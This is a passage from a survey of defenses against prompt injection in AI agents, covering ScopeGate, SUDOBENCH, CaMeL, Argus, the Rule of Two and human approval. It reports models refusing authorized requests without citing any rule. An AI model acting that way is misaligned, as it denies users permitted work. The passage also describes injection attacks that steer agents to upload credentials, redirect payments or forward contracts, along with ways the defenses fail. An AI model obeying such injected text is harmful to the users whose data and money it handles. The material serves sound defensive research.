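In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All of them let a developer choose which tools an agent gets, but none checks by default whether the values in a particular call are authorized. For example, an agent may have a tool that changes the bank account for a merchant's payouts. If an injection makes the model supply the attacker's account number in the correct format, the framework will run the call unless the developer has added a check that blocks it.

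Mellafe Zuvic built ScopeGate, a program that sits between the model and its tools and applies these rules to every call:

1. The tool must be on a list of permitted tools.
2. Restricted values, such as account numbers, must be on an approved list.
3. A payment must be below a fixed ceiling.
4. Where a repeated call could do harm, the request must include a trusted identifier that prevents duplicates.
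5. ScopeGate refuses anything that fails a rule or causes an error.

The approved values must come from people or ordinary records, never from a model. Otherwise an injection could add the attacker's account to the list and then use it. ScopeGate refused all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorized calls that an adaptive AI attacker produced in 40 rounds. The prepared attacks had exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which accepted a payment whose amount was "not a number", a value that software uses for undefined results.

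ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in the test, but ten are too few to estimate how often it would interrupt real work. This kind of check works better for payments than for emails, because Dana's employer could list every approved bank account but not every acceptable sentence.

Software could instead give the model more information and let it decide. In *SUDOBENCH*, Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They first examined OpenClaw and three related runtimes, and found that none reliably gives the model the user's identity or permissions. They then wrote 135 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in a memo, which include sending a client contact list to a colleague. The software labels the memo's author as a verified colleague in one version and as an unverified outsider in the other. Other pairs change the permissions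 instead.

The agent must act in one version and refuse in the other, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The table gives averages for ten models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Condition | Unauthorized requests refused | Authorized requests completed | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about authority | 40% | 61.0% | 5.8% |
| Author labels and a list of permissions | 86% | 62.9% | 49.3% |
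| The same, with perfect blocking | 100% | 62.9% | 62.9% |

The extra information made the models much better at refusing but hardly better at doing authorized work. Perfect blocking didn't help with authorized work either, because software that blocks bad calls can't make the calls a model omits. In 22% of a sample of 500 failures on authorized requests, the model refused because the data seemed sensitive, without citing any rule. Some failures came from the test's five-turn limit, which accounted for 15% of failures on authorized requests when the models had the extra information.

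Siu, Shi and colleagues calculated the last row from the known correct answers, so it is an upper limit for a real system. Software can look up the user's permissions when the answer depends on them, but if it depends on who wrote the memo, the software must identify which text caused the call. Their scenarios also assume that a verified colleague may give the agent tasks, which would be unsafe if a prompt worm had infected the colleague's assistant.

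### Designs that separate text from decisions

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. This removes the need to judge the text's influence afterwards. They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees.

| Design | How it works | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
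| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change what a call contains, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make that answer wrong |
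| Dual LLM | One model plans without seeing outside text, and another reads the text but has no tools | Change the values that the second model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before the software runs it on outside data | Change the values that the program handles |
| Context minimization | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the answer through whatever text remains |

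The last design mainly protects against injections in the user's own prompt, such as text that the user has copied from a hostile website.

CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, is the most developed version of these ideas. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL as a combination of Willison's own dual LLM design with older methods for tracking how information moves through a program. Suppose Dana asks her assistant to send the signed contract to the address in her supplier's latest email. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

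1. A planning model reads Dana's request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts an address, opens the contract and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and tags it with where it came from and who may read it.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. If the email also contains an instruction to forward Dana's other contracts, this model has no way to do it.
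4. The interpreter stores the address without showing it to the planning model. The address keeps the email's tag.
5. Before sending the contract, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. The policy might require Dana's confirmation for any address that came from an email.

The injected instruction can't add a step to the program, because the planning model finished writing the program before anyone opened the email. The attacker can still change the address, and whether that works depends on the policy. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the policy requires a trusted subject line and body but accepts a recipient's address from an untrusted email. If Dana's assistant used that policy, whoever controlled the email could choose who received the contract.

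### How well CaMeL has worked

Two groups tested CaMeL in 2026, and their results depended heavily on the policies and tasks. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) used attacks that forge data instead of giving orders. These attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against an undefended agent. Separating the two models reduced this to 25.0%. Adding normal policies lowered it only slightly more, to 23.1%, because the attacks could make the quarantined model extract the wrong value.

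A strict version stopped every attack. It also tracked indirect influence, such as when outside text decides which of two paths the program takes. But complete policies are much harder to write for real work than for a test.

In *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with GPT-5.1 on tasks that involved running shell commands. CaMeL stopped 54.8% of 126 attacks, compared with 2.7% for the undefended agent, but the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 98.4% to 77.0%. In 15 of the attacks, the malicious instruction was part of the user's own request, which CaMeL trusts by design, but this explains at most 15 of its 57 failures. Kashyap and colleagues were comparing CaMeL with their own defense, and GPT-5.1 is no longer a leading model, so these figures are not a reliable forecast of how CaMeL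 would perform now.

Other researchers have extended CaMeL to new kinds of agent. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts it to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The plans are about four times as long because they have to cover many things that might appear. An attacker can still use a fake button to steer the program onto a dangerous path that was already in the plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the protection to groups of agents, so that untrusted text can't enter the instructions one agent gives another, but this kind of steering remains possible.

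CaMeL works best when the planning model can predict the steps. Dana's morning run is harder to plan because the work depends on the content of the messages. A fixed program could draft a reply to each one, but it couldn't check her calendar when a supplier proposed a date unless the planning model had planned for that case. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make the same criticism of isolation in general, because an agent that can't act on outside text also ignores genuine approvals.

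Meta's Rule of Two requires less redesign. In Meta's example, an email assistant much like Dana's could give up any one of the three risky properties. It could read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment without private data, or send messages only to trusted recipients unless a person approves the draft. For Dana, the third option gives up the least, because the assistant could still read everything overnight and hold unusual replies until morning.

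An agent's permissions can also change during a session. It might research a topic on the web without access to private data, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files. Meta acknowledges that the rule is hard to apply to background work when nobody is available to approve the agent's actions. The rule also doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions.

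### Enforcement in the operating system

Because an agent with a shell can bypass controls on its other tools, Kashyap and colleagues' system, Argus, works in the kernel, the core of the operating system that handles every request to open a file, start a program or connect to a network. In their example, a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test, and a file in the project tells the agent to upload the developer's AWS credentials. Argus responds as follows:

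1. It records the developer's request and derives a list of permissions. The agent may edit the project folder and contact an approved package registry.
2. When a program that the agent started reads the credentials, Argus marks the program as having handled sensitive data. The mark follows the data to the program that tries to upload it.
3. The kernel holds the upload before any data leaves. The destination isn't in the request, so a separate language model judges whether the upload fits the task.
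4. If the model says it doesn't, Argus ends only the uploading program, and the agent can continue with the test. After ten interventions, Argus ends the whole session.

Kashyap and colleagues ran each attack five times and counted it as successful if any run succeeded.

| Model | Attack success without Argus | Attack success with Argus | False alarms in harmless runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0% |
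| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

On average, 74.1% of attacks failed with Argus running, but this includes attacks the models resisted by themselves. Argus reduced the success rate by an average of 28.6 percentage points. Most of these figures leave out 15 attempts to disable Argus, none of which shut it down. Including them for every model hardly changes the 74.1%.

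The agents' task completion rate fell by an average of only 0.7 percentage points. Argus was good at stopping unexpected programs but worse at stopping attacks that looked like normal work. For the three models other than Opus 4.7, it stopped only 20% to 46.7% of attacks that arrived through files, search results or web pages. Three of the six attacks designed to probe its rules also succeeded against those models.

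Argus runs only on Linux and follows the programs started by one agent. It can't detect what happens inside a remote service. If Dana's assistant is allowed to connect to her mail service, forwarding a contract through it could produce the same kernel activity as sending a harmless reply. Argus would be more useful on her laptop, where a stolen login could give access to the repository and the cloud account.

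### What a person can approve

Many designs ask the user to decide the hardest cases, which works when the user can tell from the confirmation prompt whether the action is right. Dana can judge a request to send a named contract to an address she has never used. She probably can't judge a long shell command, or notice that a web address contains stolen data. Ordinary software should write the confirmation prompt, because a manipulated model could describe the action misleadingly.

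People also stop reading permission prompts when they see too many, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. This rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests are probably harmless.

In a controlled study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone.

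The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than Dana would have. Anthropic was also deciding whether to make auto mode the default, and the result favored its product. Still, the difference is too large to dismiss, and the decline during a session is what approval fatigue would produce.

Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) found in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* that careful reading may not be enough either. IBM's testers attacked two proprietary agent products in 2025. One product fixed reported problems in code after a developer tagged the report, and its makers treated the tag as consent to everything the agent then did. But an attacker could hide instructions in the report's formatting, so that the agent received them but the developer couldn't see them on the page.

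The product also allowed only certain shell commands, but some of those could start other programs. The testers used them to take control of the server running the agent, where they found copies of other repositories. In the second product, users could run unrestricted code on a server that held sensitive system information and kept data from earlier sessions. Eykholt and colleagues conclude that user approval "is not a reliable security boundary". They recommend isolating the agent's code, restricting its network access, checking its inputs and outputs, and recording its actions.

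Approval is still useful for a few important decisions that a person can understand. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections may reflect taste, but people evidently pay attention to plans. Dana's assistant could ask only about payments, deletions and messages to new recipients, which might reduce a hundred overnight questions to three at breakfast.

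### Which controls help with which failures

Most of these controls can reduce the harm a runaway loop does with the user's credentials in each round, but they do little to stop the loop. Stopping it still requires limits on calls and spending.

| Control | Injection | Poisoned or open workflow | Runaway loop | Work it prevents or slows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate read and write access | Stops changes and messages during read-only work | The same, unless bundled code finds other credentials | Stops repeated messages and orders, but not model charges | Jobs that find a problem and fix it in one run |
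| Short-lived tokens for one task | Limits the data and time available | Limits what later runs can reach | Cuts off a service when the token expires | Unplanned steps and overnight work |
| Tokens tied to one agent or machine | Stops the use of stolen tokens elsewhere | The same, but not misuse on that machine | No effect | Moving a task to another machine |
| Actor claims with separate rules | Blocks actions reserved for the user | Blocks the same actions | Can limit the agent without limiting the user | Unusual but legitimate requests by the agent |
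| Checks on each call | Blocks unapproved accounts and amounts | The same, if every call passes through the check | Can block duplicate orders | Payments to new recipients |
| CaMeL | Stops added steps and, with good policies, data theft | Helps with hostile messages, but not a poisoned plan | Little effect | Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads |
| Rule of Two | Removes one condition that serious attacks need | Helps when outsiders can start the agent | Little effect | Unattended replies to strangers |
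| Argus | Blocks many unexpected programs and connections | Should also cover bundled scripts | Stops only loops of forbidden actions | Some legitimate connections |
| Human approval | Helps if the person can recognize the harm | Misses hidden instructions and code | Pauses the loop, but may produce endless prompts | Anything that must run while the user is away |
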